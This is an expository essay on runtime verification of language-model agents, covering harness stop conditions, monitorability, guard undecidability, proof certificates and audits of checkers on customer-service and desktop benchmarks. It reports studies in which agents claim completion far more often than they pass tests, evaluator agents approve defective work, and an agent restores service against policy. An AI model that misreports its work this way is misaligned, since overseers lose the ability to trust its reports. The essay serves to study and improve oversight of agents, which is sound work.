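# What runtime verification can and cannot guarantee about language-model agents

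## The parts of a runtime check on an agent

Runtime verification checks an actual run of a system against a stated requirement. The check uses the record of the run and the state the run left behind, and its verdict covers only that run. Engineers first used it on conventional programs and now also use it on agents, which are language models that act through tools over many steps to complete a task. An agent may repair a program, book a flight or refund a customer, and it usually finishes with a message about what it did. Runtime verification gives people who rely on that message a reason to accept it beyond the message itself.

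### How an agent's run ends

A language model alone only produces text. The harness is the software around the model that supplies the tools, runs the loop, checks the work and decides when it is finished. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model a prompt containing the user's request and a list of tools. The model responds with either a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder, or a final message. The harness executes any requested call, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop stops when the model returns a message without a tool call. The log of the run consists of the recorded messages, tool calls and tool results.

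Anthropic's documentation for its Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents on the Claude models, gives an example in which a user asks Claude to fix some failing tests. Claude runs the tests and gets three failures, reads and edits the code, then reruns the tests, and all three pass. It then writes "Fixed the auth bug, all three tests pass now." The run ends because this response contains no tool call. Claude's claim matches the log, but the run would have ended the same way if Claude had written the sentence without rerunning the tests.

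Other harnesses follow the same rule. GitHub's *The agent loop*, which documents the company's Copilot command-line agent, describes the model as "the decision-maker for when to stop", and the harness makes no hidden model calls to check completion. Copilot also has a second signal, but it is still the model's own claim that the whole task is complete. In autonomous mode, the harness sends a reminder if the model stops without giving this signal. Strands Agents' *Agent Loop*, the documentation of another toolkit, treats a response with no further actions as the normal successful ending.

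General-purpose harnesses use this design because they have to handle whatever task a user types in and have no general way to tell what "finished" means for each one. They can, however, mechanically detect whether the model has requested another tool call.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Who Holds the Pen?*, ran agents built on seven models through the 87 tasks of SkillsBench, a benchmark whose official tests the agents do not see. The agents claimed completion more often than they passed, by 28.7 to 37.9 percentage points depending on the model. Because some agents may have passed without claiming to be done, this gap is the minimum share of runs that ended in a claim the official tests contradicted. The tests can also be wrong, so a few of those claims may have been true. The same agents satisfied 79.6% to 86.4% of the 509 individual directions that the researchers extracted from the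 task materials, which suggests that many runs failed on a small part of the work. *FIRE* (2026) describes a similar pattern in agents that work through a command line, which often produce the substance of a solution and then lose it during delivery.

### Where runtime verification comes from

The name "runtime verification" dates from a 2001 workshop on problems between formal verification and testing. Klaus Havelund and Grigore Rosu, early contributors at NASA's Ames Research Center, proposed a tool that checked single executions of Java programs against formulas in temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events.

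In a standard example, a program steps through a collection of items and should check that another item exists before fetching it. A monitor for this rule is a small state machine. It starts in a state called "unknown", moves to "more" when the program checks and finds another item, and returns to "unknown" when the program fetches that item. If the program fetches while the monitor is in "unknown", the monitor moves to an error state. The monitor uses only the stream of events and needs no information about the program's purpose.

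Before release, a tester chooses inputs, runs the system on them, and infers that it will behave as well on customers' inputs. With agents this inference is shaky even when the input stays the same, because the model's output varies from run to run. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 75% of trials, which has a probability of 0.75³, or about 42%, of succeeding three times in a row. A good test score therefore does not show whether a particular customer's run succeeded, whereas a runtime check examines that run.

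A proof covering all possible runs would establish in advance how an agent can behave. *AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) explains why nobody has such a proof for a language-model agent: formally verifying a neural network is NP-hard, so no known method avoids explosive growth in computation, and current models are too large to verify exhaustively. Runtime verification avoids this growth by analysing only the execution that occurred, so it proves nothing about paths the system did not take. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, therefore treats runtime verification as a complement to proof, not a replacement.

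Early monitors took their requirements as formulas, but the user of an agent usually states a requirement in English. One option is to translate the sentence into a formal language. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, reviewed 38 studies and identified this step as the bottleneck. On a single benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations into a formal planning language kept the original meaning. The reviewers gave most of the field's main claims their lowest rating for certainty.

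The other option is to have a model judge the sentence directly, without translating it. *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance* (2026) calls this runtime verification too, and uses a model that returns a separate verdict on each of many criteria written in ordinary language. The term now covers both state machines, which apply their rule the same way every time, and models, which can misread it.

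### One check from start to finish

In an example Anthropic uses, a software travel agent ends its run with the message "Your flight has been booked".

Somebody first has to state the requirement, which here is that a reservation for this passenger on this flight exists in the airline's database. It helps to do this before the work begins. *Veritas* (2026) describes a system that automatically writes checkers from the task statement and the initial state of the environment, before there is any attempt that could shape the standard. Anthropic's account of a harness for building whole applications describes a looser version, in which the working agent and an evaluating agent agree on what "done" means before the working agent writes any code. They agreed on 27 criteria for one stage of a game-making program.

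The harness then collects evidence. In *Veritas* this can include the log, the initial state and the final state; on τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, the checker receives the list of messages and the database before and after the run. The log and the final state can support different conclusions about a run. The log may contain a confirmation when the database holds no reservation, or the reservation may exist even though the agent skipped an identity check. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) distinguishes reaching the expected outcome from taking an acceptable course of action, and notes that different methods of checking observe different parts of a run.

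Next, a checker compares the evidence with the requirement and returns a verdict. The checker can be a rule, a test suite, a proof checker, a model or a person. A database query is enough for the flight. Anthropic rates checks written in code as fast, cheap and reproducible, but prone to reject valid work that departs from the expected pattern. A model judge handles open-ended work better, but its verdicts vary from one call to the next, and someone has to calibrate them against the judgement of human experts, who are slow and expensive.

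The verdict is pass, fail or unresolved. It is unresolved when the available evidence neither confirms nor refutes the claim, for instance because the database did not respond. A fail requires evidence that the reservation is missing. SpecHarness, a system that Li and colleagues built, keeps fail and unresolved separate by recording a pass or a fail only on evidence from a trusted source. An error in the validating program does not change the record. If the agent edits a file after it has passed a check, SpecHarness marks that result as stale and requires a new one.

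Finally, the harness acts on the verdict. It can accept the work, order a retry, block an action or alert a person. What it can still prevent depends on when the check ran. A gate must pass before the harness executes an action or accepts work, while a post-hoc check runs after the action or the whole run. A hook in Anthropic's toolkit can gate a single action by rejecting a tool call before it runs, and Claude then receives the rejection in place of a result. A gate can also come at the end of a run. With the `/goal` command in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a separate model tests the user's condition after every turn and decides whether the work is complete.

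### Wrong verdicts

A checker can pass wrong work, which is a false accept, or fail correct work, which is a false reject. Anthropic's engineer saw false accepts in early runs of the application-building harness, where the evaluating agent found real defects, reasoned that they did not matter much, and approved the work. Anthropic also mentions an audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, that found a potential cause of false rejects. A task could ask for a script without saying where to save it, while the tests checked only one location.

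Two rates describe a checker. The false-accept rate, α, is the share of wrong work that passes. The second rate, β, is the share of correct work that passes, so the false-reject rate is 1 − β. Neither rate alone tells a user how far to trust accepted work. For that the user needs the precision of acceptance, the share of accepted work that is in fact correct. If the agent produces correct work with probability p, then

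precision = pβ / (pβ + (1 − p)α).

If an agent gets 60 of 100 tasks right, a checker with α = 0.2 and β = 0.9 passes 54 of the 60 correct results and 8 of the 40 wrong ones, so 54 of the 62 accepted results are correct, a precision of 87%. If the agent gets only 20 tasks right, the same checker passes 18 correct results and 16 wrong ones, and precision falls to 53%.

How the harness handles unresolved verdicts affects these rates. If it holds back all unresolved work, it blocks some correct work and the effective β falls. If it lets unresolved work pass, the effective α rises.

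### Why checking is attractive

Checking an agent's work can take much less work than doing the task. The reservation query is one line, however many steps the booking took. Anthropic cites BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web but easy to confirm. For coding, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* that review by a separate model raised average accuracy on two benchmarks while adding at most 25% to the average cost. However, a harness with planning and evaluating agents that Anthropic describes cost over 20 times as much as a single agent given the same request, although it also produced a far more ambitious application.

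A checker also does not require knowledge of how the model works. Koohestani's AgentGuard observes an agent's inputs and outputs from outside, and a database query returns the same rows whichever model made the booking. This helps considerably when the model is too complex to analyze exhaustively.

The checker can also be independent of the model whose work it checks. Anthropic reports that agents tend to praise their own work even when a human would find it mediocre, and that it is far easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make the worker self-critical. Some checkers are more independent than others. A database query has nothing in common with the model, whereas a second copy of the model starts from a fresh conversation but has had the same training. The evaluator in Anthropic's harness still tended to be generous with model-written work.

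### An example: the billing service

A company might give a coding agent access to the code for its billing service and ask it to fix a bug that sometimes charges customers twice for one purchase. After several dozen tool calls, the agent stops and delivers its work report, which is its own account of what it did and achieved. The report contains five claims, each of a different kind.

- (a) *The test suite ran and all tests passed.* This is a claim about an event during the run, namely a command and its output.
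- (b) *No customer will be charged twice again.* This is a claim about every future charge, without a time limit.
- (c) *The payment provider has refunded the three affected customers.* This is a claim about the state of a system outside the code, which another company operates.
- (d) *It examined every relevant call site carefully.* A call site is a place in the code that invokes a given function. The claim concerns the agent's own conduct: which places it looked at, and with how much care.
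- (e) *The new code is clear and easy to maintain.* This is a judgement of quality, on which two competent programmers may differ without either having a fact wrong.

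## Which requirements a finite record can decide

In the billing agent's work report, claim (a), that the test suite ran and all tests passed, is about events before the report, while claim (b), "No customer will be charged twice again", is about future charges. Suppose the checker has a complete and accurate log and can read the entire final state. Real checkers often have less, but even perfect evidence leaves some requirements undecided because of their form.

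### Safety and liveness

A safety property requires that something bad never happens, for example that the agent never deletes a file outside the project folder. If the agent breaks this rule, the log contains the step where it did, and nothing the agent does later can undo the violation.

A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, for example that the agent runs the test suite. The log of an unfinished run can never show that the agent violated this property, because the agent might still run the tests at the next step.

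Leslie Lamport introduced the terms "safety" and "liveness" to the study of programs in 1977, and Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider later gave them their standard formal definitions. They treat an execution as an infinite sequence of states. If a program stops, its last state repeats forever. A property is the set of executions that satisfy it. It is a safety property if every execution that violates it has a finite beginning after which no continuation can satisfy it. It is a liveness property if every finite beginning has at least one continuation that satisfies it.

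Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is a combination of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "the service charges the customer exactly once for each purchase" combines the safety property "never more than once" with the liveness property "eventually at least once". An observer can detect a duplicate charge but can never rule out that a missing charge will arrive later.

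Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026) prove this result in a different way in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, using guarantee properties. A finite record can always confirm a guarantee property when it is true, just as it can always refute a safety property when it is false. "The agent eventually runs the test suite" is both a liveness property and a guarantee property, since the log confirms it as soon as the tests run. "The service eventually answers every request" is a liveness property but not a guarantee property, because another request can always arrive, so no finite log can confirm it.

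### Whether a verdict can still come

A monitor reads a record as it grows. In Bollig's lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026), the monitor returns "true" if every possible continuation satisfies the requirement, "false" if every continuation violates it, and a question mark otherwise. No later event can change a verdict of "true" or "false". The question mark is a form of the verdict "unresolved", but here the checker has all the existing evidence and the outcome depends on future events.

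Some requirements can never be decided from a finite record. Amjad and colleagues give the example of a rule that every request must eventually receive an acknowledgement. After any finite record, the system could produce only requests forever, which would violate the rule, or only acknowledgements, which would satisfy it. A monitor for this rule is therefore useless, because it can never reach a verdict.

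Under a common definition, a requirement is monitorable if every finite record has some continuation that would produce a verdict of "true" or "false". All safety properties and all guarantee properties are monitorable. Bollig lists two simple forms that are not: "p happens again and again forever" and "from some point on, p always holds".

Researchers also use a weaker definition of monitorability, which requires only that at least one finite record give a definite verdict. The rule "either a person approves the plan at the first step, or the service keeps completing backups forever" meets only this weaker definition. Approval at the first step satisfies the rule immediately, but without that approval, no finite record can decide whether the rule holds.

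Even the stronger definition guarantees only that a verdict is possible. A monitor for "the service never charges a customer twice" will return a question mark forever if the service works properly. *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics* (2026) gives a requirement that is monitorable under this definition even though infinitely many executions never lead to a verdict. *Time for Timed Monitorability* (2025) points out that a user who sees the question mark cannot tell whether a verdict is still possible.

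Adding a deadline often makes a requirement possible to refute. No finite record can confirm or refute the requirement that a service eventually answers every request. *Time for Timed Monitorability* contrasts this with the requirement that every request receive an answer within 745 milliseconds. A monitor can observe the deadline passing without an answer, so a finite record can refute this second requirement, but it cannot confirm it for a service with no planned end.

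| Requirement | Can a finite record refute it? | Can a finite record confirm it? |
|---|---|---|
| The service never charges a customer twice for one purchase | Yes, at the first duplicate | No |
| The agent runs the test suite at some point | No | Yes, when the suite runs |
| The service answers every request within 745 ms | Yes, when a deadline passes | No |
| The service eventually answers every request | No | No |
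| From some point on, the service makes no duplicate charges | No | No |

The table assumes that the record is still growing.

### Finished runs and unfinished futures

An agent's run ends, which changes the verdicts considerably. Amjad and colleagues distinguish a completed finite record from the finite beginning of an infinite behaviour, and logicians use different versions of temporal logic for the two. On a completed run, "eventually" means "at some step up to and including the last". If the checker can evaluate each condition, such as whether a given call took place, it can decide any temporal rule about the run by going through the log.

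In *AgentLTL*, Elkoussy and Perez (2026) write procedural rules for agents as formulas over the tool calls in a log. One example rule requires that a call to a citation tool eventually follow every search. If the log so far contains a search with no citation after it, the agent has not yet broken the rule, but it has broken it if the run ends there. Their harness therefore makes two kinds of check. Before each tool call, it examines the log and the proposed call, and it can block the call if it would definitively break a rule. It can check rules about what must eventually happen only after the run ends.

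Formulas of this kind can also refer to particular items in a log. A checker can test the requirement "the agent eventually writes back every file it reads" against a completed log by checking each file in turn, because the log lists only finitely many.

A post-hoc check finds a missing step only after the agent has stopped. *MENTOR* (2026) describes a system that checks for required steps before the agent can finish. The agent must call "done" to finish, and the system blocks that call while the task is incomplete. Its rules include steps the agent must take before calling "done". Such a check can decide whether the agent ran the tests after its last edit.

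A record of the agent's run cannot decide claim (b), "The bug will stay fixed," because the billing service keeps running after the agent finishes. The claim is a safety property of everything the service does from now on, so one duplicate charge next month would refute it, but no number of correct charges would confirm it. If the agent had claimed only that duplicates would eventually stop for good, even a duplicate charge would not refute the claim, since it might be the last one.

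A user can instead set a decidable requirement. They can ask for a test that reproduces the double charge and must fail on the old code and pass on the new code. The log shows whether it does before the run ends. They can also require that no purchase in the 30 days after release has two charges, and check this with a database query on day 31. Meeting either requirement doesn't imply claim (b), so a user who accepts the fix on that basis is still extrapolating from the cases examined.

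### Requirements that compare several runs

Suppose a company uses an agent to decide refund requests and wants it to reach the same decision whether or not the request mentions that a manager expects approval. One log contains one request and one decision. If the request mentioned the manager and the agent approved the refund, the log would be the same whether or not the remark influenced the decision.

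Some requirements apply to a whole set of runs, so it makes no sense to ask whether one run satisfies them. Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider call these hyperproperties, to distinguish them from ordinary properties, which each run either satisfies or does not. The standard example, from computer security, is that a system's public outputs should not depend on its secret inputs. The requirement that an agent succeed in 95% of its runs is also a hyperproperty.

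One log cannot show whether the manager's remark matters, but two logs can show that the agent violates the strict requirement to make identical decisions with and without it. The harness can produce the second log by running the agent again on the same request without the remark. If the decisions differ, the two logs are a counterexample. Matching decisions don't prove that the agent meets the requirement, because it covers all requests and remarks and the two runs test only one of each.

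If a language-model agent makes different decisions with the remark and without it, the remark may not be the cause, because the agent can decide differently on two runs with identical input. To measure the remark's influence, the company has to run both versions repeatedly and compare how often the agent approves. Bollig notes that researchers have developed runtime monitors for hyperproperties.

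### A limit on exact checkers

Since nobody can observe all future charges, a checker might analyze the new code to determine what it will do. Computability theory, the study of which problems an algorithm can solve, limits this approach. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) states the limit for checkers that examine a language model's output.

A policy is the set of forbidden outputs. A guard is a program that receives a prompt and an output, always finishes, and either blocks the output or passes it. The guard is sound if it blocks every forbidden output, permissive if it passes every permitted one, and exact if it does both. If "wrong work" means forbidden output, a sound guard has a false-accept rate α of zero, and a permissive guard has β = 1. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a guard that blocks everything is sound and a guard that passes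 everything is permissive.

A policy is decidable if some algorithm gives the correct answer for every string in finite time. Theorem 1 assumes that every finite string is a possible output of the model, for some prompt and some random choices. It has two parts:

- A decidable policy has an exact guard, and an undecidable policy has none.
- Any guard for an undecidable policy makes infinitely many mistakes. If the guard is sound, there is no end to the permitted outputs that it blocks. If it is permissive, there is no end to the forbidden outputs that it lets through.

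An exact guard exists if and only if some algorithm decides the policy. If such an algorithm exists, it can serve as the guard. Conversely, suppose we have an exact guard and want to know whether some string is forbidden. The guard also needs a prompt, so we go through all combinations of prompts and random choices until the model produces the string. The search ends because every string is a possible output. We then give the prompt and the string to the guard, whose verdict is correct by assumption. This works for every string, so it decides the policy.

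A guard for an undecidable policy must be wrong on infinitely many strings. If it were wrong on only finitely many, we could list those strings in a table and reverse the guard's verdict on each of them. The guard and the table together would then decide the policy, which is impossible. This is also true when the guard is a language model.

To apply this to claim (b), suppose the outputs are programs and the policy forbids every program that would charge a customer twice for one purchase on some sequence of requests. For any computation, we can write a billing program that runs the computation without charging anyone and then, if the computation finishes, charges a customer twice for one purchase. This program breaks the policy exactly when the computation finishes. A checker that could decide whether any program breaks the policy could therefore determine whether any computation finishes,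 and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can do that.

Amer and colleagues prove a general version of this argument for every policy that judges programs only by the actions they perform and that forbids some programs and permits others. A related result is that one can, in principle, find all the double-charging programs by running every program on every input for longer and longer and noting each duplicate charge, but no procedure can produce a complete list of the programs that never make one.

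A programmer may well be able to prove that the agent's fix, twenty lines of billing code, is correct. The theorem concerns a single checker that has to be right about every program.

### How much the theorem excludes

The theorem concerns how many strings a guard gets wrong, regardless of how often they occur, so it sets no lower bound on average error, as Amer and colleagues show. Some finite set of strings accounts for more than 99.9% of the outputs a model produces in ordinary use. A guard that passes the permitted strings in this set and blocks everything else is sound, and it blocks a permitted output less than 0.1% of the time. A guard can therefore make errors on infinitely many strings and still have a very low error rate. Building such a guard still requires knowing which strings in the set are permitted, and for an undecidable policy no single algorithm can determine this for every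 finite set.

A low average error rate also gives little protection against an attacker who searches for outputs that the guard gets wrong, because the search makes those outputs more common than usual.

The theorem does not apply to outputs of bounded length. If a model stops at some maximum length, as deployed models do, only finitely many outputs are possible, and a finite table of the forbidden ones gives an exact guard. Such a table may be impractical, though. There are about 2 × 10³⁰¹ strings of at most 1,000 binary digits, and for an undecidable policy no algorithm can construct the correct table for every length. The theorem also does not apply to programs that must halt within a number of steps computable from their text, since the checker can run each one and see whether it performs a forbidden action. Policies about form, such as a list of banned phrases, are decidable without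 any of these limits.

The paper is an unreviewed preprint, marked version 0.1, and discloses that AI tools were used in preparing it. Its unreviewed status matters little because most of the mathematics is older, as Amer and colleagues acknowledge. Henry Rice proved in 1953 that no algorithm decides any non-trivial property of the results that programs compute. Fred Cohen showed in 1987 that no algorithm decides whether a program is a virus. In 2006, Kevin Hamlen, Greg Morrisett and Fred Schneider showed that analysing a program before it runs can exactly enforce a property only if the property is decidable, which is close to the first part of Theorem 1. David Glukhov and colleagues had already applied Rice's theorem to the censorship of language-model output in work published in 2024. The preprint's contribution is to put these results into one framework for guards and specify where they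 stop applying.

The theorem refutes a vendor's promise that a filter will catch every harmful program and pass every harmless one. But it is not a reason to reject a filter with a good measured error rate, or a monitor that stops specified actions when a program attempts them.

### Proofs and certificates

A checker that has only the program text must find the reasons for its verdict itself. An agent can instead find them and supply a certificate, which is evidence that a simple algorithm can check. If the agent claims that a program is faulty, the certificate can be an input that triggers the fault, and the checker runs the program on it. A claim that the program is correct needs a proof as its certificate. Finding a proof may take a long search with no guarantee of success, but checking one only requires confirming that each step follows from what came before.

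Suppose the billing agent's fix keeps a set of order numbers, initially empty, and handles each payment request like this:

```
handle(order):
    if order is not in charged:
        send_charge(order)
        add order to charged
```

The program must send at most one charge for each order number, however many requests arrive. Tests can cover only some of the possible sequences of requests, so the agent supplies an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and remains true after every request. The invariant is that c(o), the number of charges sent so far for order o, is 1 if o is in the set and 0 otherwise.

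The checker has three things to confirm:

1. The invariant holds at the start. The set is empty and the program has sent no charges, so c(o) = 0 for every order.
2. Each request preserves it. If the order is in the set, nothing changes. If it is not, c(o) was 0, the program sends one charge, c(o) becomes 1, and the order enters the set.
3. The invariant implies the requirement. Since c(o) is always 0 or 1, it never exceeds 1.

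By induction, the requirement holds after any number of requests. The checker has examined three small statements that together cover an unlimited number of future requests, which no log of the service could do.

Suppose the agent had offered the simpler invariant that c(o) is never more than 1. This is true of the program, but it fails at step 2 because it does not rule out an order that has one charge and is missing from the set. The next request for such an order would produce a second charge. The program never reaches that state, but the simpler invariant is too weak to prove this, so the checker rejects the proof even though the claim is true. The agent has to find the stronger invariant that links the charges to the set.

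*SCHWARZ* (Ke, Wu and Li, 2026) presents a system that divides the verification of C and Rust programs between an agent and a checker. The agent proposes invariants and intermediate steps. In the checker, trusted software translates the program and these proposals into logical formulas, and a solver looks for a case in which the premises hold and the conclusion fails. The system accepts a step only if the solver proves that no such case exists, so a timeout does not count as success. If the agent claims that a program is faulty, it has to supply a failing input, which the checker replays.

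On 1,000 C tasks averaging 1,427 lines, the system accepted 915 results: 601 proofs of safety and 314 replayed failures. None contradicted the benchmark's known answers. Without the checker, the same model labelled 998 programs safe or unsafe. Seventeen of those labels were wrong, including ten that declared a faulty program safe. The scores imply that the other 981 were correct, so the checked system avoided the wrong answers but also gave fewer correct ones. Across all their benchmarks, Ke and colleagues attribute roughly 80% of the unresolved cases to features that their translation or solvers did not yet support, such as certain mathematical library functions. They also rely on the translation and the solvers being correct, since a mistake in either could let through a false proof.

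Better software could recover many of those cases, but any checker that never accepts a false proof must leave some correct programs without a certificate. If every program that never double-charges had a certificate the checker accepts, a machine could list exactly those programs by generating every possible certificate and keeping the accepted ones. No procedure can produce such a list.

A valid proof's conclusion also depends on its assumptions. The billing proof assumes that the program handles one request at a time, that it never crashes between sending a charge and recording it, and that nobody empties the set. If it crashes between those two steps and the customer tries again, the program sends a second charge.

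The formal requirement may also differ from what the user meant. The proof is about order numbers, but claim (b) is about customers and purchases. If a customer presses the payment button twice and the website creates two order numbers, the program sends one charge for each. The customer then pays twice for one purchase, although the proof is still valid. This could be the bug the company asked the agent to fix.

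The evaluation by Ke and colleagues does not test for this kind of mismatch, because every benchmark task comes with its formal target already written. Users of agents mostly write their requirements in English, and the review by Dantas and colleagues showed how easily translation into a formal language changes the meaning. Amer and colleagues likewise point out that enforcing a policy exactly does not establish that it captures what its writers wanted to prevent. Somebody who knows the billing business still has to read the formal requirement and decide whether "order number" is the right unit. Here they have only one sentence to check, however long the code and the proof become.

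## What the checker can observe, and what happens when it cannot read the state

Even a checker with a complete log and access to the whole final state cannot decide every requirement, and most checkers have less evidence than that. A checker for a customer-service agent may receive only the log, and one for an agent that operates a desktop may receive only screenshots. The billing company's checker cannot read the payment provider's accounts, which determine whether claim (c), about the refunds, is true.

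### Situations that look the same

Xiaowei Huang's *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* states the basic limit. A situation is a complete run together with the true state of the world around it. Let q(z) be everything the checker observes in situation z, and let f(z) be whether the requirement holds there. An exact checker is a function h that turns every observation into the correct verdict, so that h(q(z)) = f(z) for every situation z that could occur. By Proposition 1, such a function exists if and only if any two situations with the same observation also have the same truth value.

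To prove this, first suppose an exact checker exists and two situations look the same to it. It returns the same verdict for both, and both verdicts are correct, so the requirement either holds in both situations or fails in both. Conversely, suppose the requirement always has the same truth value in situations that look the same. Then a table that maps each possible observation to the truth value its situations share is an exact checker. The proposition only concerns whether a correct function exists, so the table may be impossible to compute in practice.

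A checker therefore cannot be exact if even one pair of situations looks the same to it but has opposite truth values. This holds whether the checker is a rule, a person or a very capable model, and rereading the same log does not help. Random guessing does not help either, because the checker still passes correct and wrong work at the same rate within a group of situations that look the same. This means α = β, so the formula for the precision of acceptance reduces to p, the share of correct work in that group before any check.

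A checker that cannot read the full state can still avoid mistakes if it can return "unresolved". It returns pass or fail when every situation that could have produced the observation calls for the same verdict, and "unresolved" otherwise.

### Recorded and true contract status

In the telecom part of τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, the agent must never restore a suspended phone line whose contract has ended. Huang distinguishes two versions of this rule.

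The first version concerns the recorded status. Once a tool result has shown that a line's contract has ended, the agent must not restore that line. The log contains both the tool result and any restoration, so it always determines whether the agent complied. A short program can check this exactly by searching the log for a restoration that follows such a result.

The second version forbids restoring a line whose contract has actually ended, whatever the record shows. Suppose in one run the contract is valid until December, and the agent reads that date and restores the line. In another run, the customer cancelled the contract by letter last week but nobody has updated the record, so the agent reads the same date and restores the line. The two logs are identical, but the agent broke the rule only in the second run, so no checker that reads only the log can be right about both.

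Querying the company's database would not distinguish these two runs, because the database contains the outdated date. A query would help if the log had no date because the agent never looked up the contract. The two versions of the rule are equivalent only if the records are always up to date and the agent has always retrieved them. A company that assumes this excludes the problem cases from consideration, but it cannot tell from the log whether the assumption is true.

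The checker has the same problem with the agent's beliefs and intentions, which a log of messages and tool calls does not directly record.

### An audit of 456 telecom runs

Huang applied four kinds of check to 456 published runs from the telecom benchmark, four attempts at each of 114 tasks. The agent was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, so the results are evidence about the checks, not about how often current agents fail. The table shows how many runs at least one check had flagged after Huang added each kind.

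| Check added | What it reads | Runs flagged so far | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome check | The final state and a list of required actions | 231 | How the agent reached the outcome |
| Rule checker | The complete log | 391 | Rules nobody listed, the agent's reasons, and facts missing from the log |
| Support check | What the agent had read before each decision | 401 | Whether a well-supported action is correct or allowed |
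| Trained monitor | The events so far | 407 | Failures of a kind absent from its training labels |

The outcome check, which is the benchmark's own scoring, catches some failures that nothing else does. In one run, the agent worked for 49 steps without breaking a rule or claiming success, but it never fixed the customer's problem.

The rule checker tests 20 rules taken from the company's policy and troubleshooting guide. The rule about contracts applied in the 32 runs where the agent read a record of an ended contract. The agent restored the line anyway in 30 of these runs, and the benchmark scored 22 of the 30 as successes. In one of the 22, the agent read that the contract had ended on 31 January 2025. The customer paid an overdue bill, and the agent restored the line and later transferred the customer to a human employee. The run passed because the outcome check required only the transfer.

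The benchmark's outcome check can require an action but cannot forbid one. These false accepts are not examples of Proposition 1, because the log contained both the expired date and the restoration, and the outcome check had no requirement about either.

A flag from the rule checker does not always indicate harm to a customer. Huang's counts add up to 540 breaches, excluding those of a formatting rule that almost every run broke. Four rules about which diagnostic checks a fault calls for account for 307 of the 540. The checker could apply these four rules because it had the benchmark's list of the faults in each task, which the agent never saw. Huang also describes the 20 rules as one interpretation of one policy. A second program written from the same rules gave the same verdict in every case, which is evidence that the code is correct but does not test the interpretation.

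The support check tests whether the agent had grounds for what it did. For example, the agent may say that it has fixed a fault only if its own diagnostic has shown a healthy result since its last change. This check flagged 117 runs, 71 of which the outcome check had passed. In one flagged run, the agent read twice that the customer had used 8.7 of 15 gigabytes, told them they had plenty left, and then sold them an extra gigabyte for $2. It had checked the price and stayed within the permitted amount, so it broke none of the listed rules. An unsupported claim can still be true, so the support check does not establish that the other 116 runs went wrong.

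The monitor is a statistical classifier that predicts from the events so far whether a run will fail. When Huang trained it on the benchmark's outcome scores, it detected 161 of the 231 failures but none of the 30 forbidden restorations. When he trained it on the restorations instead, it detected 22 of the 30, but 42 of its 64 alarms were false. A monitor trained on the results of an outcome check therefore tends to miss what the check misses.

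Only the outcome-trained monitor flagged the last six runs, which took the total from 401 to 407. All six had passed the outcome check, and Huang set the alarm threshold to allow false alarms on up to 10% of passing runs, so the six may contain no failures. The remaining 49 runs may still contain failures, because each method checks only for its own kind of failure. None of the four methods could check the true-status version of the contract rule.

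### How settings differ in what a checker can read

A state channel is a way for the checker to read the state that a claim is about without relying on the agent's word. Settings can be ranked roughly by the quality of this channel:

1. **Databases and files.** The harness can query these directly, and the stored record is often the very thing the requirement is about. An airline reservation exists because the airline's database contains it.
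2. **Screens.** A screen displays part of the state at one moment. A saved document and an unsaved one can look identical.
3. **Third-party systems.** Another organisation holds the state. The checker can read only what that organisation exposes, and the information may be out of date.
4. **Physical and social outcomes.** Often no system stores the fact at all. To find out whether a parcel reached the right person or an apology satisfied a customer, the checker has to rely on sensors or on what people report.

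The order has exceptions. For example, if a payment provider lets the company query individual refunds, the results are better evidence than a screenshot of the company's own software.

### Screenshots compared with stored state

In *OpenComputer*, Wei, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared the first two kinds of channel on desktop software. They built checkers for 33 applications that read the application's internal state through debugging interfaces, settings databases or saved files. They asked people to judge 120 completed runs. The state-reading checkers agreed with the human verdict on 113. A model judge that used the agent's recorded reasoning and actions to choose which screenshots to inspect agreed on 95.

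Important mistakes can take up very little of a crowded screen. An agent might type two values into one spreadsheet cell instead of two neighbouring cells, or edit a field in a mostly collapsed panel. In a terminal, the line that would reveal the mistake may have scrolled out of view.

The comparison favours the state-reading checkers in two ways. Wei and colleagues kept only tasks that such checkers could decide, and set aside 17 others. For instance, a drawing program's file may list an arrow and two boxes without making clear whether the arrow visibly connects them, so a screenshot is better evidence. An automatic process had also repaired the state-reading checkers, raising their agreement with the human verdicts from about 85% to 94%. The model judge agreed with those verdicts 79% of the time, so more than half of the checkers' final advantage came from the repairs.

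Access to the state does not help much if the checker reads the wrong part of it. In *VeriCUA*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared three checkers on phone tasks (AndroidWorld), desktop tasks (OSWorld) and scientific software (ScienceBoard). The first was a model that judged the recorded observations of a run in a single call. The second was a script that a model wrote for each task to query the stored state. The third was their own system, VeriCUA, which first explores the application to learn where it keeps its data and then inspects both the screen and the stored state.

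The table gives the false-accept rate α and the share β of correct work that passes, both in percent. Unresolved runs count as rejected.

| Tasks | Single-call judge: α / β | Generated script: α / β | VeriCUA: α / β | Runs VeriCUA left unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld | 15.4 / 69.7 | 16.9 / 84.8 | 7.7 / 87.9 | 18 |
| OSWorld | 27.9 / 75.0 | 25.9 / 78.1 | 13.9 / 71.3 | 22 |
| ScienceBoard | 24.8 / 60.0 | 21.7 / 72.5 | 5.4 / 60.0 | 30 |

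On the phone tasks, the generated script passed slightly more wrong work than the single-call judge, even though the script could read the stored state. A script written without exploring the application can look in the wrong place for the relevant data. VeriCUA had the lowest α in all three settings, but on OSWorld and ScienceBoard it also passed less of the correct work than the script did.

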